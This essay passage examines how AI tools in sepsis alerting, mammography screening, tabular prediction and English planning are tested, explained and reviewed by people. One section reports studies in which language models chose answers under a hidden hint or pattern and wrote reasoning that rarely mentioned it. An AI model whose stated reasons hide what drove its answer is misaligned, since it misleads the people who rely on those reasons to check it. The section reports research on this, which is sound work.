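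Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers count. The new version calculates a score every 15 minutes, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports its accuracy both per hospital stay and per score. Per stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. Per score, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% were right, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-score figures are closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer each alarm.

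Hospitals have been slow to replace the old model. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### Silent running beside current practice

In a silent trial, the model processes real cases as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output. This tests the live data feed as well as the model. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. It had an AUC of 0.90 in development and 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The bad predictions could not have affected anyone's treatment because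 no clinician had seen them.

Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the data used to judge the model. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alarm can prompt doctors to do both, which may make a false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although the share of patients recorded with sepsis did not rise significantly after the switch. Testing both versions with their output hidden would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals already relied on the alarms for patient care and could not turn them off.

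A silent trial cannot show whether the system helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a trial can't directly establish that a tool saves pathologists work, because nobody is using the tool yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent trials vary in method and have no standard, so a buyer should ask what a supplier's trial measured. Traders do something similar when they run a strategy on live prices with imaginary money, which checks the software and the data but not the effect of real orders on the price.

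### A randomised trial

Researchers can test whether a system improves results by randomly assigning people to care with or without it. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether the system is used, so researchers can measure its effect without knowing how it works. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

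*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening found in each group and how much mammogram reading it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) gives the totals.

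| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not show that AI reduces them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly met that standard.

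The value of the extra detections is also unclear. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but the calculation, 338 ÷ (338 + 82), counts every extra cancer found as a success. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems reasonable for the invasive cancers, but it is less clear for the 23 extra cancers that had not yet spread beyond the ducts or lobules, about half of which were high-grade.

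Even with these doubts, MASAI gives a screening service much better grounds for trusting an opaque model than an explanation of the model's scores would. But the trial tested the software together with radiologists, who can be misled by a wrong score, so it doesn't show that the software could read mammograms alone.

Sepsis alarms have less evidence of this kind. Wong and colleagues measured how accurate Epic's model was, but not its effect on deaths. In a randomised trial in an emergency department, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when an early warning system alerted doctors and pharmacists. An alarm with many false positives may therefore still be useful if staff can check it quickly.

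Trading firms can randomise small choices, such as which of two programs carries out an order, but they cannot rerun a year of the market without their strategy. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, consider this lack of controlled experiments one of the main reasons false discoveries survive in finance.

### Monitoring after each update

A trial tests one version of a system, and the supplier may have replaced it by the time the results arrive. The MASAI trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and used version 1.7 of its software, but its main result did not appear until 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers,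 which radiologists had missed, the share barely changed, from 44.5% to 45.0%.

Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for each update is unrealistic. A more practical check is to keep a fixed set of cases with known outcomes, run every new version on it, and have experts review the cases where the old and new versions disagree. If the supplier gives enough notice, the operator can then run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, without using its output, before switching.

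Accuracy can also drift while the software stays the same, because patients, equipment and staff habits change. False alarms are fairly easy to track, since somebody responds to each one. To find missed cases, staff have to examine patients the system did not flag. This need not be expensive. In the 2021 Michigan study, about 5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis. At that rate, staff reviewing 200 such records would find about 10 missed cases, enough to reveal a serious problem.

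Little is known about how often hospitals do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for governing models but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in practice.

### What the tests miss

Serious failures are often too rare to show up in a test. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. A thousand cases without a fault therefore only rule out faults more common than about one in 333. A system that passed this test and makes 200 decisions a day could still go wrong every day or two. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault takes about three million cases. Grid operators cannot observe three million storms, so they have to simulate them, and a simulation only includes the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.

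Tests also use past cases, so their results may not hold when conditions change. Operators can partly guard against this by checking whether new inputs look like those in the test data. Such a check could have caught the new image format in the kidney study. It would not catch a change in what the same inputs mean, such as a market that now reacts to the same news within minutes instead of hours. Dehkordi and colleagues found that the commercial models' readings of morning news matched the price change up to the market's opening but not the change after it, so a trader who bought at the opening would have been too late to profit.

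People's reactions to a system can make it look more or less accurate than it is. If a sepsis alarm leads to early treatment and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, so a more effective alarm may look less accurate. In trading, a backtest normally assumes that the strategy's own trades would not have changed past prices. Dehkordi and colleagues cite a strategy based on ChatGPT's reading of headlines that became unprofitable once a purchase and sale together cost 0.2%. A large order can cost that much just by moving the price, and if other firms' systems respond to the same headlines, the price may move before the order arrives.

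## Choosing between a model people can read and one they cannot

Tests can show how often a model is wrong, but they seldom show why, and they miss any fault present in both the training data and the test data. Someone who can read the model may spot such a fault before it harms anyone. An operator must therefore decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for a readable model. The alternative is to use an opaque model and rely on after-the-fact explanations, which a separate method produces for its outputs. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published opposite answers to this question within a few months of each other.

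### London's case and Rudin's

London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on knowing how treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories have also often misled them. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because theory suggested this would keep the cancer from returning, until a series of trials proved them wrong. Another trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and the researchers stopped it early because more of those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying.

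London argues that patients need tested accuracy. If a hospital picks the less accurate of two models because its staff can read it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He adds that an experienced doctor's judgement is opaque too. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and he wants trials that compare each system with usual care. His argument therefore depends on the quality of the tests, and few systems have had a trial like the Swedish one for breast screening.

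Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models are not usually less accurate than black boxes. When the data are a table of meaningful inputs, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. For example, she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because her team could read the models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

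Simple models are also easier to use correctly. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. With two inputs, about 2% of forms would contain an error.

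Rudin thinks after-the-fact explanations make things worse. She says most of them are second models that imitate the first. An imitation that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees 90% of the time misrepresents it in a tenth of cases, without showing which. The imitation may also reach the same output in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may only have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

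*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation that only approximates a system can still improve clinicians' working knowledge of it and make them more accurate when they use it. Researchers can test that claim and measure how much accuracy readable models lose.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Comparisons on tables of data now usually include the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It learns one curve for each input, plus some grids for pairs of inputs, and adds them up:

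score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … + f₁₂(age, blood pressure) + …

A reviewer can plot each curve and see how the model uses a variable such as age. The usual opaque alternative is boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared these methods and RuleFit, which produces a weighted list of if-then rules, on 24 real datasets, including credit, health and marketing data.

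| Model | Can people read it? | Average AUC | Parts a reviewer would have to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| EBM | Yes, one curve at a time | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| RuleFit | Yes, rule by rule | 0.900 | 133 |

The EBM loses almost no accuracy, but its lookup tables have more than 2,000 entries. Someone can check whether each curve looks sensible, but hardly anyone could work out a prediction by hand. RuleFit's shorter model loses more accuracy, and even 133 rules, typically with three or four conditions each, would fill several pages. On three small medical datasets, with 155 to 768 patients, Krishnamoorthy's own compact model beat all the others by 0.005 to 0.010. A complex model is more likely to memorise noise when the dataset is small.

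Older readable models can be much less accurate than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with a fixed weight for each, came within 0.04 of the best opaque model on three datasets but fell more than 0.4 behind on three others. A team that tries only logistic regression may therefore wrongly conclude that readable models don't work for its problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model as short as possible took significantly longer to train.

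Rudin's claim has become harder to defend since she made it, because opaque models for tables have improved quickly. Developers now train large neural networks, called tabular foundation models, on huge numbers of artificial tables. These models take the operator's past cases as part of their input and predict new ones without further training. LightGBM came third in the June 2025 ranking published with the benchmark *TabArena* (2025). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 ranking, in which LightGBM came 25th and nearly every model above it was a foundation model.

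TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a method rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten times for every loss. The best foundation model scored 1,957, LightGBM 1,410 and the EBM 1,254. By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and the best foundation model should beat the EBM on about 98%.

A method can win by a tiny margin, though. Cheng and colleagues also list how much lower the error would be with the best method for each dataset, picked with hindsight. On average, it would be 20.6% lower than the EBM's, 17.1% lower than LightGBM's and 4.4% lower than the leading foundation model's. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, cutting its error by 20.6% would raise the AUC to 0.921. The EBM falls further behind LightGBM when predicting a quantity, such as a price, than when sorting cases into categories.

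These averages may not apply to a particular hospital. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that one leading foundation model, TabPFN-3, beat boosted trees on small sets of diabetes and heart patients. But it did worse than boosted trees on two large collections of intensive-care records, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which earlier machine-learning methods did no better than logistic regression at predicting patients' outcomes, though early studies of the TabPFN models found them as good or better. The only reliable way to find out how much accuracy an operator would lose by choosing a readable model is to fit both kinds of model to the operator's own data and compare them on cases not used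 to fit either.

It is less clear what a readable model would be for images. A scan may have a million pixels, each meaningless alone, so a table of pixel weights would be useless. Even Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains here, though she argues that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. For example, in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to estimate features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then to grade arthritis from those features alone. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on knees but less accurate at identifying bird species. A doctor can correct a wrongly reported bone spur and see the grade change, but still can't tell how the network got from the pixels to the bone spur.

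Readable models of text exist for narrow sorting tasks. A developer can give each word a weight and add up the weights, which may be enough to send complaints to the right department. The same model would treat "no sign of pneumonia" almost like "sign of pneumonia", because it ignores word order. Nobody has a readable model that can summarise a patient's record or answer a question about a planning application, so the operator has to choose between an opaque model and a person for such work.

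### Asthma and the Shapley value

Reading a model can reveal errors that a test would miss, and Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015. Researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment. The error would have made the models look more accurate when tested on held-out patients from the same hospitals, because those patients had received the same care.

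SHAP is commonly used to explain a prediction of an opaque model by attributing it to the individual inputs (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

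Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient when it is given neither her age nor the fact that she has asthma. Her age alone raises the prediction to 20%, her asthma alone lowers it to 6%, and the two together give 8%.

| Order | Change from age | Change from asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10% to 20%: +10 | 20% to 8%: −12 |
| Asthma first | 6% to 8%: +2 | 10% to 6%: −4 |
| Average | +6 | −8 |

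Age gets plus 6 points and asthma minus 8, which together account for the fall from 10% to 8%. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets to evaluate, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

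The minus 8 correctly describes how the model made its prediction, but it doesn't explain the disease. A doctor who reads it as "asthma protects this patient" may put her in danger by sending her home. Rudin's complaint about imperfect imitations doesn't apply here, because the calculation is exact.

Shapley values also depend on which patients the analyst chooses as a comparison group, and users rarely see that choice. Most models need a value for every input, so the software represents an unknown input by substituting values from the comparison group and averaging the predictions. In the example, the group is a mix of patients. If the analyst used only asthma patients, with a similar spread of ages, every substituted value would come from someone with asthma. The prediction would then start at 6%, and age would raise it to 8%. Age would get plus 2 percentage points and asthma zero, so the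 explanation would no longer show the dangerous pattern, even though the model had not changed.

With an EBM, a reviewer can see how asthma affects the model's predictions for all patients before the hospital uses it, ask a doctor about the effect, and set that term to zero. Plotting Shapley values for many patients might reveal the same pattern in an opaque model, but removing it would require retraining and retesting the model. Setting the EBM's term to zero isn't a complete fix, because other inputs, such as an inhaler prescription, may carry the same information.

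London argues instead that the model is right about asthma if the question is who will die under current care. Its data are unsuitable for deciding who needs care, and this is true for every patient, because all their outcomes depended on their treatment. Reviewers noticed the asthma result because it was absurd. They might have accepted an equally misleading curve that looked plausible, and felt more confident for having read it. London is right about this, but reading a model can still catch some faults that a test on past records cannot, and a trial would have had to put patients at risk to expose the asthma error.

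### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation is most useful if it helps people reject wrong outputs and keep right ones. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model was using.

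Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of old patients, but this did not help clinicians much. The 2.3-point difference heatmaps made with the biased model could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

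*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the fall of 9.1 points in a passage on the counterproductive effects of explanations. This criticism of the heatmaps is unfair, because accuracy fell further without them. They did not prevent the harm, but the study gives no reason to think they added to it.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions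 in sequence, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Heatmaps may be a poor kind of explanation. They show which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not how the model used them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog. The same imaging review reports better results for counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the output to change. In an experiment with 118 people, counterfactual explanations scored better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and trust and satisfaction are poor measures of whether someone would notice a mistake.

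Some evidence favours explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied members of the public reading radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong answer moved people towards the right one, apparently by making them reconsider their own. This may not carry over to a busy ward, where staff are short of time and prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

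Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, think it is a mistake to give doctors a finished conclusion and then try to justify it. In their example, one patient is getting worse and another is recovering, but their measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements would give both patients the same prediction and the same explanation. The doctor would learn more from a plain chart of each patient's last 24 hours.

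### Reasons written by language models

Language models give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap or a list of Shapley values. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such reasons with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

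The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was right. But when they kept only the cases where the model's answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

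Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only weakly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis in 30% of cases, compared with 25–31% for those who saw only the diagnosis. Reasoning seems to have helped more by leading doctors to accept correct diagnoses, which they did 91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90% when they saw only the diagnosis. They accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained mistakes. The list of five possible diagnoses gave the worst results. When its first suggestion was wrong, 63–80% of answers matched it. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list makes doctors less likely to consider diagnoses that aren't on it.

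A model's explanation may also be convincing but have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

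Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same weakness. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option B. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures may not hold for their successors, but the test is easy to repeat on new models.

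How much it matters whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones depends on what the reader needs them for. If a model writes that a lesion in the liver has a calcified rim, a radiologist can check the scan, and the observation is useful if the rim is there, whatever led the model to write it. An auditor who wants to know why a bank's model turned down an applicant can't rely on the stated reasons, because a good argument for refusing is no evidence that the applicant's postcode played no part. The auditor has to change the postcode, run the case again and see whether the decision changes, which is close to the test Lumbroso proposes for coding agents. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that fluent but incorrect reasons can hide errors, and recommends matching the form of support to the task. For some tasks, showing the probability of each possible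 answer may work better than giving reasons.

### Matching the model to the decision

For decisions about individual people based on a table of data, such as loans or the risk of sepsis, an operator should start with a readable model. The loss of accuracy is often small, the data are likely to contain misleading patterns like the asthma one, and the people affected may have a legal right to an explanation. The operator should still fit an opaque model as well, to measure how much more accurate it is. Even a small difference can matter. The 2021 Michigan study of Epic's alarm covered 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, so a model that caught two percentage points more of them with the same number of alarms would have found about 51 more. If the gap is that large on the hospital's own patients, staff should look for the pattern the opaque model is using and try adding it to the readable one.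 If they can't, London's argument applies, and the hospital should use the opaque model under the conditions he sets.

For medical images, an opaque model backed by a good trial is usually the better choice. A mark on a mammogram is useful because a radiologist can look at that spot and judge it. A hospital can also combine the two kinds of model. A network measures the size of a tumour on a scan, a radiologist can check the measurement, and a short scoring table combines it with the patient's age and test results.

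Grid operators can accept an opaque model more easily when they can check its output another way. If software proposes a switching plan to relieve an overloaded line, operators can simulate the network to see whether the plan works. They can check a forecast of tomorrow's demand within a day. But a wrong choice about which old cables to replace may not show for years, and the records are full of mistakes. Rudin's experience in New York favours a readable model for these decisions.

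In fast trading, nobody has time to read an explanation before an order goes out. A readable model helps before launch, when the firm is looking for faults, and after a loss, when the firm has to decide whether to restart it. Firms that choose an opaque model for its higher returns have to rely more on position and loss limits.

When a planning officer uses a language model to summarise 300 letters of objection, the most useful explanation is a reference to the letter and paragraph behind each point. The officer can check a sample of these references in a few minutes, and may find objections the summary left out by reading some of the letters it doesn't cite.

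## Having a person approve each decision in planning and medicine

A planning officer who checks an AI summary against the original letters is doing human review on a small scale. When the software also proposes the decision, the officer has to judge the whole case before approving or overruling the proposal. Organisations keep a person in this position to catch errors that testing missed, weigh facts the software never received, and answer for the result.

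Reviewers need time to examine the case and enough skill to decide it themselves. They also need some information from outside the software, because someone who sees only the software's description of a case can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. Finally, they need the authority to refuse without being penalized for it. For example, an officer may have the right to reject a recommendation, but if accepting it takes one click, rejecting it means writing a page, and her manager ranks staff by the number of cases they close, she will probably reject fewer recommendations than she should.

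### England's AI planning assistant

England's housing ministry, MHCLG, is paying Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty £8.2 million to build an assistant for planning officers. The ministry's June press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), calls it Augmented Planning Decisions, while announcements since October call it PlanAssist. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) records the change of name, and the developers, contract size and first three test councils (Barnet, Camden and Dorset) are the same under both names.

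When a householder applies to extend a loft, the system first checks that the applicant has sent all the required documents and drawings, according to OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*. It compares the site with maps and with restrictions such as tree protection orders. It then finds the national and local policies that apply, assesses whether the extension complies with them, and summarises the comments from neighbours and official consultees. Finally, it drafts the officer's report and recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it, according to Maltby and Leow (2026) in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*.

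Separate AI agents do small parts of this work. O'Malley writes in *Here's how the government is using AI* that one agent might only identify the type of house, and another might measure a single wall. He also heard of plans for "judge" agents that would criticise the others' work before an officer saw it. These agents could catch a misread measurement, but they may share the other agents' mistakes if they are built on the same model.

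The officer sees the case on one screen, with a citation for each policy so that she can check it. Larter and Thacker (2026) write for Google DeepMind, in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, that officers review every line, can edit the reasoning, and keep the authority to approve or reject the application. The system records its work at every step. The officer therefore takes responsibility for a report that the software first drafted, including the reasons and the proposed conditions.

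The government wants to cut the average time for a householder application from eight weeks to four. In the trial result published so far, Larter and Thacker (2026) report in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that the tool reduces assessment times by up to 58%. Urbanist Architecture points out that this is the officer's working time, not the applicant's wait. An officer who used to spend five hours on an application could save almost three, but councils normally have to give neighbours 21 days to comment, and software cannot shorten that. The contract notice quoted in Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* (2026) sets out a long-term vision of "near-instant decisions for straightforward applications". Unless the consultation rule changes, those decisions could be near-instant only once the comments were in.

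It is also unclear how much of officers' time the tool could free. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a blog post, puts householder applications at around 70% of an officer's workload, but the press release gives nearly 70% as their share of all applications. An application for a loft extension takes less work than one for a housing estate, so householder applications probably make up a smaller share of the work than of the total number of applications.

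Officers approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes, according to Google DeepMind figures in OKDIARIO. The newspaper notes that this measures what officers accepted, not how often the tool was right, and that nobody has published the number of applications, the number of errors, or how the developers measured the time saved. The approval rate could be high because the reports were good or because officers were hurried. Officers did change some reports, so they were not approving everything automatically, but the changes could be anything from corrected spelling to a reversed recommendation.

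Twelve more councils are joining a 12-month trial on live applications. If the trial goes well, the government intends to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027, though councils will be free to decline it.

### How a recommendation becomes the decision

Critics of such tools worry that the officer will sign whatever the software recommends. PlanAssist saves officers some of the work through which they used to form their own view. An officer who has studied the drawings, looked up the policies and read the letters usually has an opinion before she starts writing. With PlanAssist, she can start from a finished recommendation and look for reasons to disagree, which takes less than half the time.

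Omissions are the hardest errors to find by checking a draft report's citations. A planning officer can catch a misquoted policy by looking up the cited text, but the draft has no citation for what it leaves out, such as a conservation area that nobody has digitised or a valid point in a badly written letter. Urbanist Architecture warns that a report with omissions can look reassuringly complete, and advises officers to check for them as closely as they check the conclusions.

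People can review a machine-written text without catching its errors. The Tom's Hardware article *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* describes how the manager of Kingsland, Georgia, had a chatbot write local laws. The council passed the data-centre ordinance 3–0, although it reportedly referred to a type of industrial zone that the city does not have. The water superintendent had read another of these ordinances before it went to the council, but when reporters asked him about it, he didn't recognise one of its fees and said another was a mistake. The manager maintained that every ordinance gets human review. That may well be true, but several people had a chance to read these texts and none of them stopped the errors.

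MHCLG responds that the tool helps officers decide but does not decide for them. A qualified officer must review and approve every assessment, and the ministry promises that weighing competing considerations "remains with the officer, and that will not change". This seems to conflict with the contract, because Dezeen's list of the processes that AI will automate includes decision reasoning and evaluating the planning balance, which is that same weighing. The ministry may mean only that the software will draft the weighing and the officer will make the final judgment, but she would still be starting from a draft she did not choose.

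The promise gives officers the authority to refuse, but it doesn't ensure they have enough time or independent information, and incentives may discourage them from disagreeing with a recommendation. Ministers can let applicants bypass a council that decides too slowly or loses too many appeals, and in England only applicants can appeal. Officers therefore risk an appeal if they refuse an application recommended for approval, but usually not if they approve too readily.

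Councillors will also review fewer decisions. New rules that took effect on 31 October 2026, the day after the ministry announced the larger trial, limit their ability to call a decision in to a committee. The LGA, which represents councils, warns in *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026) that this risks eroding the committees' democratic role. The rules are unrelated to AI, but they make the officer's own check more important.

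The Planning Inspectorate, which hears appeals, says in its September 2026 guidance that councils using AI to summarise comments must still provide the original documents (Haycock, 2026, *AI In Planning Casework*). An inspector can then read the letters instead of relying on the summary.

Human planners aren't consistent either, which is the best argument for using such tools. The Journal's opinion piece *AI could be the tool* criticises Ireland's planning system for depending on near-perfect judgement by officials, and suggests using computers to monitor them. If a planning officer decided first and the software then looked for policies she had missed, she would have to form her own view. But this would save much less time, and saving time is the main reason England is buying the tool.

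Reviewing a plan for a whole neighbourhood is different because there is no single correct answer to check it against. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model to lay out land uses and roads one piece at a time, using a score for access to services, green space and traffic. Its layouts scored higher than those of human experts on these measures. Planners still have to decide whether the measures are the right ones and who loses from the result. For example, a layout could put 90% of residents within a short walk of a clinic while the other 10% all live on the same poor estate, and a planner who sees only the total score would miss this.

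### How often doctors catch the machine's mistakes

The evidence on human review is better in medicine, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about cases whose answers are known. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, and they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

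| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time. These figures don't show how they would have graded the same images unaided, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder images. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

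Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, and a larger study suggests that seniority offers weaker protection. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who benefited from AI. Wrong AI predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

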